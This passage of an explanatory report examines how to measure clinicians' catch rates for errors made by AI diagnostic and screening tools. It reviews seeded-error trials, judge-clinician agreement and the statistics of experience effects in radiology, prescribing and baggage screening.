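Here p_o is the share of decisions on which the judge and the clinicians agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own number of "unsafe" labels but assigned them at random. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. The value of p_e is 0.500 × 0.235 for agreement on "unsafe" plus 0.500 × 0.765 for agreement on "safe", or 0.50. A kappa of 0.21 therefore means that they agreed on about 60.5% of decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

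The same three numbers also imply roughly how 1,000 decisions would divide:

| | Clinicians: unsafe | Clinicians: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: unsafe** | 170 | 330 |
| **Judge: safe** | 65 | 435 |

Using the judge's rate instead of the clinicians' would more than double any estimate of harm. Even if the hospital halved the estimate to correct for this, it could still focus on the wrong cases, because the clinicians considered about two thirds of the judge's flagged decisions safe, and the judge missed more than a quarter of the decisions they considered unsafe.

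Changing the judge also changes the rate. On one set of replays with acceptable diagnoses, the original judge flagged a potentially unsafe decision in 98.0%, while a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, flagged one in 74.5%.

The clinicians' ratings also vary too much to serve as a fixed standard. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure of agreement that allows for several raters and ordered scales, was 0.63 for whether the final diagnosis was acceptable but only 0.23 for potential harm. In a pilot, ten clinicians rated the same 50 AI errors, and their kappa for moderate or severe harm was 0.16. Chen and colleagues suggest that clinicians differ over which omissions count, how long a treatment can wait and where moderate harm becomes severe. Another panel could reasonably have produced a rate noticeably different from 23.5%.

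NOHARM reports a much higher figure for agreement among its raters, but it can't be compared directly with a kappa or alpha for harm. The figure is 95.5% concordance on which options were appropriate or inappropriate, not on how harmful they were. Three ratings count as concordant if they fall within a three-point range on a nine-point scale, and the figure isn't corrected for chance. NOHARM had also already dropped any case that a specialist reviewer rejected.

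High agreement can also hide a fault in the scoring rules. Gringras had two physicians and an automated judge score 100 answers with the same rubric. The kappa between the physicians was 0.578, and the judge agreed with each of them about as well or better. Yet a second automated assessment, using a more detailed procedure, found harmful omissions in 551 answers, 477 of which the first judge had scored zero for omission harm. Gringras traces the difference to the rubric, which limited the penalty for a refusal if the model referred the patient to useful help, so better raters using the same rubric would have made the same judgment.

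Hospitals can still use an automated judge to screen large numbers of decisions if clinicians check a random sample. Chen and colleagues had clinicians check 300 of their 1,289 replays, oversampling those the judge had flagged and weighting the results to correct for this. Checking only a sample widens the margin of error. Their estimate that 55.2% of correctly diagnosed replays included a risky decision has a 95% confidence interval of 42.9% to 66.9%.

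Bad harm ratings also distort the catch rate. Suppose doctors review the 500 decisions that the judge flagged in the table above. They reject 80% of the 170 that are also unsafe according to the clinical reference, and accept the other 330 because they see nothing wrong with them. The doctors have caught 136 of 170 errors, but if the researchers treat every flag as an error, they will report a catch rate of 27% (136 of 500).

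## Measuring how often users catch errors

A hospital can't easily measure a catch rate by watching its doctors at work, because an observer wouldn't know whether the model's answer was right when a doctor accepted it. At an error rate of 6%, experts would have to check 1,000 answers to find 60 errors, and then work out what the doctor did with each one. Researchers therefore plant errors and count how many users miss, as Skitka did in her joystick experiment with students. The method is simple, but each design choice can raise or lower the measured catch rate.

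### Designing a seeded-error experiment

To measure how often its junior doctors catch wrong doses in a model's answers, the hospital would first have to choose which errors to show them. Almost everyone would notice a thousandfold overdose of digoxin, and nobody could notice an error that depends on a blood result missing from the case, so testing either would reveal little. The model's own past mistakes are the best source, but invented errors are easier to control. For their prescribing test, Lyell and colleagues chose drugs that the patient should always avoid, so nobody could dispute whether a student had been wrong. Real errors are often more debatable and may be easier to miss.

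The hospital then has to decide how often the errors appear. If half the answers are wrong, the doctors may become suspicious, but if one in fifty is wrong, the experiment needs a huge number of cases. Most researchers settle for an unrealistically high rate. In a mammography experiment Sánchez describes, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Lyell and colleagues warn that people miss more failures when a system is highly accurate. If so, experiments with frequent errors overstate how often users catch errors in ordinary use.

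Next, the hospital randomly assigns the answers. It can give flawed answers to some doctors and correct answers to others, or give every doctor a mixture. A mixture needs fewer doctors because each one serves as her own comparison, but a doctor who spots one error may distrust everything that follows. In both designs, every case should appear with a correct answer for some doctors and a wrong one for others. Otherwise the errors may happen to fall on the harder cases. Adding a group that works without AI costs more, but it shows how many of the mistakes doctors would have made anyway.

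Asking each doctor to write down a dose before she sees the model's answer helps distinguish doctors who defer to a wrong answer from those who would have made the same error themselves. Lyell and colleagues mention an experiment by Goddard's group in which general practitioners changed correct prescribing decisions to incorrect ones after seeing wrong advice. The drawback is that this step probably raises the catch rate, because it gives the doctor her own figure to compare with the model's, which she may not have on a busy shift.

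Researchers can avoid this by testing the same people twice, once with the tool and once without, but people are not always consistent, which makes the tool's effect harder to measure. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) found that about 28% of readers' decisions in the British breast-screening trial differed between the two sessions.

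Finally, the people who score the answers shouldn't know which doctors received errors, because a scorer who expects a mistake may see one in a vague answer. Blinding can fail if an answer repeats a planted error word for word, since a scorer who knows the planted errors can then identify the doctor's group. A detailed scoring guide, written in advance, leaves less room for such guesses to affect the scores.

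### A trial of physicians with AI training

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial in Pakistan in which researchers put deliberate errors into a language model's diagnostic recommendations. NEJM AI published the results in 2026. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and half to receive recommendations with errors in three of the six cases.

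The trial's public registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), describes the scoring. For each case, physicians earned points for listing three possible diagnoses, giving the findings for and against them, naming the most likely one and proposing up to three next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to.

In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained errors scored 73.3%. For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. The training clearly did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice, but because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Qazi, Ali and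 colleagues (2026) later tested behavioral nudges as another form of protection in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

#### Why the effect is 14 points and not 11.6

Subtracting 73.3 from 84.9 gives 11.6 percentage points, but the headline result is 14.0 (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The larger figure is an *adjusted* difference. Randomisation makes two groups alike on average, but with only 22 people in each, one group can easily end up with more of the stronger physicians. A regression model estimates how much such differences matter and removes them. In a simple linear model:

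raw difference = adjusted effect + difference due to the make-up of the groups

The model estimates that the errors lowered scores by 14.0 points, but that the physicians who received them would have scored about 2.4 points higher than the others if both groups had received the same advice. The raw difference of 11.6 points therefore understates the effect of the errors. For the leading diagnosis, adjustment also widens the gap, from 14.4 points to 18.3.

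Both versions average over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the planted errors had no effect on the other three, the adjusted effect on the flawed cases was about twice as large, or 28 points. The same reasoning gives a rough catch rate. If the physicians who received errors scored 90.5% for the leading diagnosis on their three clean cases, as the other group did, they must have scored about 62% on the flawed ones to average 76.1%. Some of that 62% came from physicians who never looked at the advice and so had no errors to catch. NEJM Clinician, a publication that summarises medical research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

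The trial also had no group working without AI, so the 14 points include shared errors and measure how much worse wrong advice is than right advice. To learn how much worse wrong advice is than no advice, a hospital would need a trial that also tests clinicians without AI, such as one reported by McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication. Clinicians in that trial correctly diagnosed 73.0% of cases unaided. Their accuracy rose 2.9 points with a standard AI model and fell 11.3 points with a systematically biased one. The gap between the two AI conditions was therefore 14.2 points, of which 11.3 were a loss compared with working alone.

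### What 66 encounters can settle

In Qazi's trial, 22 physicians each faced three planted errors, for a total of 66 encounters. The registered plan was for 25 physicians in each group, which was expected to be enough to detect an 8-point difference. Sixty-six encounters are enough to show that wrong advice lowers scores on average, but far too few to show which physicians are most at risk.

The encounters are also *clustered*, because a careful physician tends to be careful on all three cases. If each person contributes m encounters and the correlation between one person's results is ρ, then:

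effective number of encounters = actual number / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, the 66 encounters carry as much information as about 41 independent ones. If physicians caught 62% of the errors, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 77%.

Splitting the physicians into 11 with less experience and 11 with more leaves 33 encounters in each half, which provide about as much information as 21 independent ones. The margin of error on the difference between the halves is about 30 percentage points in either direction. If the more experienced physicians caught 20 points more of the errors in the sample, the true difference could be anything from 10 points in favour of the less experienced to 50 points in favour of the more experienced. The true difference would have to be about 42 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so a finding of "no significant difference"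 in a sample this size would be very weak evidence that experience doesn't matter.

The usual approximation for the number of independent encounters needed in each half is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them. For catch rates of 55% and 70%, n is about 159. Allowing for clustering raises this to about 255 encounters, or 85 physicians, in each half. A trial would need 170 physicians who receive errors, nearly eight times as many as Qazi's group had.

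Showing each physician ten errors instead of three would produce 110 encounters from the 11 physicians in each half, but only about as much information as 30 independent encounters. More errors would still be valuable if they covered more areas of medicine. Physicians in the trial saw errors in at most six vignettes, so even thousands of participants couldn't show how well people catch the mistakes that GPT-4o makes in other areas.

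### Earlier evidence from prescribing and mammography

Researchers were planting errors in clinical software long before language models existed. In a 2011 review, Goddard and colleagues pooled comparable results and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This increase is relative, so a 20% rate of wrong decisions would rise to about 25%, and a 50% rate to 63%. The studies vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular tool.

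An unaided comparison separates the harm of faulty alerts from the benefit of correct ones, as the prescribing test shows. All 120 students worked through scenarios with correct alerts, with faulty alerts and with no alerts. They missed 49.1% of the dangerous prescriptions without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% when the system failed to warn them. If Lyell and colleagues had compared only the two kinds of alert, as Qazi's trial compared two kinds of advice, they would have reported a gap of 69.5 points. That gap combines a 40.8-point reduction in missed errors from correct alerts with a 28.7-point increase when the system failed to warn, both measured against having no alerts.

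For dangerous prescriptions, the alerts would therefore do more good than harm unless the system missed more than about 59% of them, assuming students behaved the same at any failure rate. This estimate leaves out false alerts. Students withheld a safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios with a false alert, compared with 7.4% without alerts, even though the researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the on-screen drug reference.

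Lyell and colleagues calculated that they needed 120 participants to detect a difference of 25 points. They detected no effect of longer scenarios and interruptions on reliance, but they could have missed moderate effects. Without alerts, students missed nearly half of the dangerous prescriptions in both short and long scenarios, so the long ones may not have been much harder.

The British mammography screening trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had failed to mark, too few to show how readers behave when it fails. Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases with 30 cancers, of which the software had missed 20. It had placed no marks in nine of these and had marked only the wrong places in the other 11. They kept other features close to those of the original trial so that readers wouldn't notice how much worse the software was performing.

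Twenty readers using the software recommended recall for only 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the original trial. The new cancers might have been harder to see, so the researchers showed the same films to 19 other readers without the software. For cancers the software had not marked, these readers made the correct decision 46% of the time, compared with 21% for readers using the software.

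Some of this gap may have other causes. The researchers thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they couldn't assign readers at random. The readers without software also did better on cancers that the software had marked correctly (90% against 81%), although this difference could be due to chance. They also recalled more healthy women, so they may have been readier to recall anyone. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. If those six are excluded, the figures for unmarked cancers rise to 33% with the software and 54% without, and the gap shrinks only slightly, to 21 points.

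A later study had a stronger design because the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without software, six months apart. Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reports that they identified 37.4% of the cancers the software did not mark when they worked alone, and 30.1% when they used it, counting cancers that appeared within a year. Their detection rate for all cancers that appeared within a year hardly changed (63.2% alone and 62% with the software), and the British trial had also found no average effect.

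| Study | Tool's failure | Wrong decisions without the tool | Wrong decisions when the tool failed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | No alert for a dangerous drug | 49.1% | 77.8% | 1.6 |
| Lyell and colleagues | False alert for a safe drug | 7.4% | 64.3% | 8.7 |
| Alberdi and colleagues | No marks on a film with cancer | 54% | 79% | 1.5 |
| Patient Care Online | Cancer not marked | 62.6% | 69.9% | 1.1 |

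The false alerts have by far the highest ratio because students seldom withheld a safe drug without being told to. For unmarked cancers, the increase of about 7 points in the later study is probably a better guide than the 25 points in Alberdi's, since the later comparison doesn't depend on two groups of readers being alike.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers who missed an unmarked cancer may have seen the abnormality but decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it. This could be sensible, because the software put so many marks on healthy breasts that a film without any was informative. Telling readers to search more carefully wouldn't help much if they had already found the cancer and dismissed it.

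### Choosing what to measure

A user can recognise that the AI is wrong and still do what it suggests. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues tested this in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) with 20 radiology residents and 15 invented breast-imaging cases. For each case, the residents read a description of the scans and an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with an estimate that agreed with expert opinion and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Each resident saw only one version of each case, and the researchers randomly assigned who saw which set of versions.

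For every case, the residents first gave a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast finding looks. They then chose among annual screening, earlier follow-up, more imaging and a biopsy. Wrong estimates reduced the share of correct classifications from 72.7% to 62.0%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The share of correct management choices fell from 84.0% to 67.3%, which was statistically significant. Most of the decline occurred among residents early in their training. Researchers who recorded only the classification might have concluded that the wrong estimates had little effect.

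Among the cases that residents classified correctly despite a wrong estimate, 19.4% (about 18 of 93) still ended with management that matched the wrong estimate. Counting every correct classification as a catch would overstate the catch rate, because treatment depends on the management decision.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues write that these residents "altered" their management, but the researchers didn't record what anyone would have chosen before seeing the estimate. Residents who saw correct estimates also chose the wrong management in 24 of 150 evaluations. Some of the 18 may therefore be ordinary mistakes that happened to agree with the AI.

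The paper's evidence that management is the weaker point also conflicts with its own counts. It reports the opposite pattern, a wrong classification with correct management, at a rate of only 4.3%. But if 18 of the 93 correct classifications (19.4%) led to wrong management, at most 75 evaluations were right on both counts. Residents chose the correct management 101 times, so at least 26 of the 150 evaluations (17%) must have combined it with a wrong classification. The 19.4% is still a good reason not to measure classification alone, but it doesn't establish that residents usually go wrong at management.

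Stated trust is an even less direct measure of the final decision. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) used an online survey company to recruit 59 people who said they were registered nurses and nine who said they were physicians. Each participant accepted or rejected 21 AI recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong, and rated their trust in each. After adjustment, trust was about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, but participants still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748).

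The study's conditions should have helped the participants. After every case, they learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost points for their decision. Doctors and nurses rarely get such quick feedback at work. But most participants were nurses, whose jobs may not involve making these diagnoses, and participants couldn't accept part of a recommendation or ask a colleague.

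Everyone who saw a given case received the same correct or incorrect advice, so part of the difference in trust may come from the cases themselves. There was also no unaided group, so we can't tell how many of the 374 acceptances were shared errors.

How a study counts missing answers can also shift its results. Half of the participants had 45 seconds for each case, and 50 of their decisions went unrecorded. Choudhury and colleagues counted these as rejections. Leaving them out raises acceptance of wrong advice only slightly, from 50.0% to 51.7%, but lowers rejection of correct advice from 16.5% to 13.1%.

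A catch rate needs to be reported with the share of correct recommendations that users reject. The participants in this pilot rejected half of the wrong recommendations and about a sixth of the correct ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. If the same rates applied to a model with a 6% error rate, users would reject 30 of the 60 wrong recommendations in every 1,000, along with about 155 correct ones. But more than half of the advice in the pilot was wrong, and people who saw fewer errors would probably reject less of both kinds.

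## Comparing novice and expert clinicians

Qazi's trial had too few physicians to show whether experience helps people catch a model's errors. Several studies in radiology set out to compare readers at different levels, including the mammography experiment that began with ten correct suggestions and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. In that experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to give each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category after seeing a suggested one. The researchers simulated the AI, so they could decide which suggestions would be wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group classified correctly:

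| Readers | After a correct suggestion | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was correct, the three groups scored within three percentage points of each other. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still misread more than half of the mammograms. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the AI gets right would see almost no difference between experience levels.

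The last column looks like a measure of deference, but some of these readers may have made the same mistakes alone. Let u be the share of the mammograms that a group would classify correctly without AI, and d the share of those correct judgments that its members give up after a wrong suggestion. If a wrong suggestion never leads anyone to the right answer, then:

accuracy after a wrong suggestion = u × (1 − d)

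If both groups would have scored 80% alone, the inexperienced readers gave up about 75% of their correct judgments and the very experienced about 43%. But if the inexperienced readers would have scored only 35% alone, both groups gave up about 43%, and the whole gap between their scores comes from skill at reading mammograms. The similar scores after correct suggestions don't show that the groups were equally skilled, because a correct suggestion can raise a weak reader's score to that of a strong one. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had not compared these results with radiologists' performance without AI.

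Without that comparison, the figures can be used to estimate gross harm but not net harm. The scores also understate how often readers rejected a wrong suggestion, because BI-RADS has several categories and a reader can reject the suggested category but choose another wrong one.

In announcing the results, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023) said the team planned to use eye tracking to study how radiologists make decisions with AI. A later mammography study examined where readers looked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, median sensitivity, the share of cancers a reader finds, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Readers also looked less closely at these cases, and experience can't help a radiologist judge a spot she barely looks at.

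### False alarms in brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists examined 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. They read every scan once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless spot as an aneurysm.

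Three of the readers were residents with a year or less in neuroradiology, three were certified radiologists and three were certified neuroradiologists. Each group made 30 ratings of the falsely marked spots under each condition:

| Readers | Rated unremarkable without AI | Rated unremarkable with AI | Follow-up recommended without AI | Follow-up recommended with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 (63.3%) | 7 (23.3%) | 10 | 22 |
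| Moderately experienced | 18 (60.0%) | 14 (46.7%) | 11 | 12 |
| Very experienced | 19 (63.3%) | 19 (63.3%) | 11 | 9 |

Without AI, the three groups called almost the same number of these spots unremarkable, so the differences that appeared with AI look like deference rather than a difference in reading skill. Not every changed rating was necessarily an uncaught error, because some readers may have moved only from "certainly not present" to "likely not present". The follow-up recommendations are closer to what would happen to a patient, and among the residents they more than doubled. The whole increase was in further MRI scans. The residents recommended an invasive catheter examination only once under each condition.

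With only three readers in each group, one suggestible resident could account for most of the change. Kim and colleagues also tested each group separately and found a significant change in ratings only among the residents, which does not test whether the groups differed. Even so, a drop from 19 to 7 in one group and no change in the other is hard to attribute entirely to chance.

The software also helped the residents more than anyone else. They found 69% of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it. Since three residents looked for 12 aneurysms each, that is about 11 more detections, compared with 12 more follow-up recommendations for harmless spots. A hospital might well accept that trade-off, although its own scans would contain a different mix of aneurysms and false alarms.

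The neuroradiologists resisted false alarms, but they may still be misled when the software misses an aneurysm. Many readers assumed that the developers had tuned the software to miss very little, and they worried less about misses. Recognising a false alarm may also not be enough to protect the patient. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked spot for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm.

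### Specialists, other physicians and trainees

*Do as AI say* (Gaube et al.) compared radiologists with physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who have less training in radiology. Among the non-radiologists, 41.7% gave a wrong diagnosis every time they received wrong advice, compared with 27.5% of the radiologists. Another 17.3% of the non-radiologists and 28.3% of the radiologists rejected all the wrong advice.

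Radiologists did better on both measures, but the groups overlapped a great deal. If a hospital let only radiologists use the tool, its users would still include many people who always followed wrong advice, and it would exclude some physicians who never did. These individual labels are also unreliable if each person sees only a few errors. Someone who follows wrong advice half the time has a one in four chance of following it twice in a row, and would then look like someone who always follows it.

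Choudhury and colleagues describe a study by Küper's group in which 223 dermatologists judged skin images with AI advice. The dermatologists relied on correct advice more than on wrong advice, but relied mostly on their own judgment. In Choudhury's own pilot, where most participants were nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The dermatologists were working within their own specialty, which may explain part of the difference, but the tasks were also different.

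The pilot also provides weak evidence that experience helps. The gap between trust ratings for correct and wrong recommendations was 0.7 points larger, on a seven-point scale, among participants with more than ten years of experience. The analysis was exploratory and measured trust rather than which recommendations people accepted.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger contrast. The study tested software that highlights signs of autism in a child's medical notes and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees reviewed four cases each, two of them with the software. After a wrong suggestion, participants who had not finished their medical training made the correct decision 0% of the time, compared with 66.7% for those who had.

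Those percentages come from four decisions in one group and six in the other. With none correct out of four, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 60%. Comparing the two groups directly with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the difference could be due to chance. Leroy and colleagues report a significant interaction between training and whether the suggestion was correct (p = 0.031), but that test also uses the 32 decisions made after correct suggestions, and it treats decisions by the same person as independent.

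The test material was also flawed. Six of the ten decisions after wrong suggestions concerned one child, whose notes still said that the child had autism. The researchers had meant to remove that sentence. Participants could therefore catch the wrong suggestion by reading the notes carefully, without special knowledge of autism, but only two of the six did.

### Average effects in 140 radiologists

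Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found that experience poorly predicted which radiologists benefit from AI. In the study, 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patient cases, with and without AI. For each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung, they gave a probability from 0 to 100, and their error was the distance between that number and a reference probability. The effect of AI on each radiologist was their average error without it minus their average error with it, so a positive number means that AI helped.

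The effects ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4, a substantial spread given that the radiologists' average errors without AI ran from about 6 to 14 points. Yu and colleagues tried to predict the effect from years of experience (divided at the median of six), specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools. None of these predicted it, alone or together. With all three combined, the radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points and those predicted to gain less improved by 0.09.

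The AI's accuracy mattered much more. The radiologists' errors shrank by 0.7 points on average when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference, but grew by 16.8 points when it was more than 80 points off.

These large AI errors were rare. The analysis included 176,130 assessments in which the AI was within 20 points of the reference and only 371 in which it was more than 80 points off. If the more experienced radiologists lost only 8 points on those 371 assessments and the less experienced lost 25, that large difference in resistance to bad advice would change the average effect of AI by less than 0.04 points. The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups' averages extended about 0.3 points in each direction, so the comparison could not have detected such a difference.

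Yu's finding is therefore compatible with Dratsch's. Yu and colleagues compared experience groups across all of the AI's advice, most of which was nearly right, and Dratsch's experience groups also had similar results when the advice was right. A hospital needs the average effect to decide who should have the tool, but to estimate the harm from the tool's errors, it needs to know what happens in the rare cases where the tool is badly wrong.

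### The best readers and the hardest cancers

The 50 readers in the British breast-screening trial were all experienced, but their skill varied widely. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) scored each reader on the 180 mammograms she had read without the software. The score was the share of women with cancer she recalled for tests minus the share of healthy women she recalled. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76, where guessing would give about 0 and perfect reading would give 1.

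Povyakalo and colleagues called a cancer difficult if at least half of the readers had missed it without the software. Using the software had opposite effects on two groups:

| Readers | Cancers | Share recalled without software | Change with software (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 with scores below 0.65 | 45 easier ones | 89.8% | +1.6 points (0.3 to 2.8) |
| 6 with scores of 0.65 or more | 15 difficult ones | 40.4% | −14.5 points (−25.7 to −3.4) |

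With the software, the 44 readers made about 32 more correct decisions out of nearly 2,000, and the six best readers made about 13 fewer out of 89. The software had correctly marked only four of the difficult cancers, so on most of them the best readers saw marks in the wrong places or none at all.

The confidence intervals understate the uncertainty in this result, because Povyakalo and colleagues chose the 0.65 cut-off between groups after seeing where the software seemed to help and where it seemed to hurt. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and the team that ran the original trial had found no evidence that the software affected able and less able readers differently.

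A second problem is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose 50 equally skilled readers each judge ten films, with a 70% chance of judging each correctly. Seven or eight readers will probably get at least nine right by luck. If all 50 then judge ten more films with a tool that has no effect, those high scorers will average about seven, and the tool will seem to have harmed the highest scorers and helped the lowest.

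Using the same X-rays to measure both a radiologist's unaided error and the effect of AI can be misleading. When Yu and colleagues did this, the weaker radiologists appeared to benefit much more from AI. The relationship between unaided error and benefit was no longer significant when they used a separate set of X-rays for each measurement.

Povyakalo and colleagues used the same films to rank readers and to measure the software's effect. They thought regression to the mean had little influence, because a reader's score was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers she recalled without the software (p = 0.08). This is weak evidence, because the result was close to significance and the score is partly calculated from that share. A stronger test would rank readers on one set of films and measure the software's effect on another.

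### Why experts can lose more and still catch more

The effect on the best readers, if real, can be consistent with the studies in which experts resist wrong advice better than novices, because an expert has more correct judgments to lose. For example, suppose a novice working alone would be right on 30% of the difficult cases that the AI gets wrong. If she gives up 70% of her correct judgments after seeing the AI's advice, she ends up right on 9%, a loss of 21 percentage points. An expert who would be right on 80% of the same cases and gives up only 35% of her correct judgments ends up right on 52%, a loss of 28 points.

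The expert catches nearly six times as many errors as the novice. But wrong advice lowers her accuracy by 28 percentage points and the novice's by only 21, because the novice was already getting most of these cases wrong when working alone. Researchers who measure only accuracy after wrong advice will conclude that expertise protects people, while those who measure the drop from working alone could conclude that wrong advice harms experts more.

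The size of the loss depends on the cases, because clinicians can lose only the correct answers they would have given alone. If a case is so hard that nobody gets it right alone, neither group can lose anything. Kim's residents and neuroradiologists called about the same share of the harmless spots unremarkable when they worked alone, so both groups had about the same amount to lose, but the residents lost far more. Povyakalo's six best readers started out ahead of the others on difficult cancers, at 40.4% against 29.3%, so they had more to lose.

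Correct advice also affects novices and experts differently. An expert often knows the answer already, so the advice adds little. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a benefit for physicians who lack expertise in the task. The residents in the aneurysm study gained the most from the software's correct marks but also deferred most to its wrong ones.

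### Airport baggage screening

Airport screeners are a useful comparison because they also search X-ray images for something rare and dangerous. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 30 certified screeners and 31 students found guns and knives in images of bags. Half of each group could use an aid that displayed a warning when it detected a possible weapon. The aid was 75% reliable; it sometimes raised a false alarm or marked the wrong object, but it never missed a weapon.

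The aid improved the students' ability to distinguish bags with weapons from bags without them, raising their score from 1.15 to 1.49 on a scale where 0 means guessing. The screeners' score barely changed (2.29 without the aid and 2.33 with it). The difference between the two groups' improvements just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The students marked the weapon's position correctly in 42% of the relevant images without the aid and 57% with it, still well below the 74% that the screeners achieved without it.

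Chavaillaz and colleagues had expected novices to follow the aid more often than screeners, but screeners agreed with 76% of its warnings and students with 58%. These figures combine correct and false warnings, so they don't show which group was better at catching the aid's errors. For example, if three quarters of the warnings were correct, a screener who accepted 95% of the correct ones and 19% of the false ones would agree with 76% overall. A student who accepted 60% of the correct ones and 52% of the false ones would agree with 58%. The screener would then reject 81% of the false warnings and the student only 48%.

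The aid's "no target" messages are easier to interpret because they were always right. Screeners agreed with 96% of them and students with 88%. The comparison leaves out three of the 15 screeners who had the aid, because they chose to work without it. On these bags, the screeners followed the aid more often because they were more often correct. An overall rate of agreement with AI is therefore a poor measure of automation bias in any field, unless researchers report correct and wrong advice separately.

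Research on screeners might also explain why experience matters in some medical studies and not in others. Chavaillaz and colleagues cite a four-year study of 5,717 screeners in which detection improved quickly during roughly the first 50 hours of computer-based training and slowly after that. If radiologists learn the same way, the gap between Kim's residents and neuroradiologists should be much larger than the gap between Yu's radiologists with more than six years of experience and those with less.

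Dratsch's results don't fit that pattern well. After wrong suggestions, moderately experienced readers scored only 5 points higher than inexperienced readers, while very experienced readers scored almost 21 points higher than moderately experienced ones. Readers may learn to resist wrong advice later than they learn the basics of finding abnormalities, but an experiment with 27 readers is weak evidence for this.

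### Measured skill and years of practice

For most purposes, a hospital would learn more from testing its staff than from counting their years of practice. Yu and colleagues found that a radiologist's error without AI strongly predicted their error with it, even on different X-rays. With AI, radiologists with the smallest unaided errors averaged about 8 points of error, and those with the largest averaged about 15. Unaided skill did not reliably predict how much AI would help.

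Years of experience and qualifications can also be misleading measures of skill at a particular task. Without the software, participants in the autism study who had finished medical training made the correct decision in 68% of cases, compared with 65% for those still in training. In the aneurysm study, the certified radiologists working unaided found 97% of the aneurysms and the residents 69%, but the residents correctly identified more of the patients who had none (81% against 70%). Which group ranks higher therefore depends on whether missed aneurysms or needless scans are the greater concern.

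Unaided skill roughly limits how many of the software's errors a reader catches, since someone who can't recognise an aneurysm on her own will seldom notice that the software has missed one. But two equally skilled readers can defer to the software to different degrees. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring how radiologists respond to the tool on cases that resemble the hospital's own patients.

Testing every individual that thoroughly would take too many cases. If a radiologist sees 12 wrong suggestions, as Dratsch's readers did, and catches six, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from 21% to 79%. A hospital could more realistically use one set of cases to sort its readers into two or three groups by unaided skill, then measure each group's catch rate on a different set with planted errors. Years of practice are a reasonable substitute for measured skill when the gap is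 as wide as that between a first-year resident and a neuroradiologist, but a poor one for ranking colleagues who have all practised for some time.

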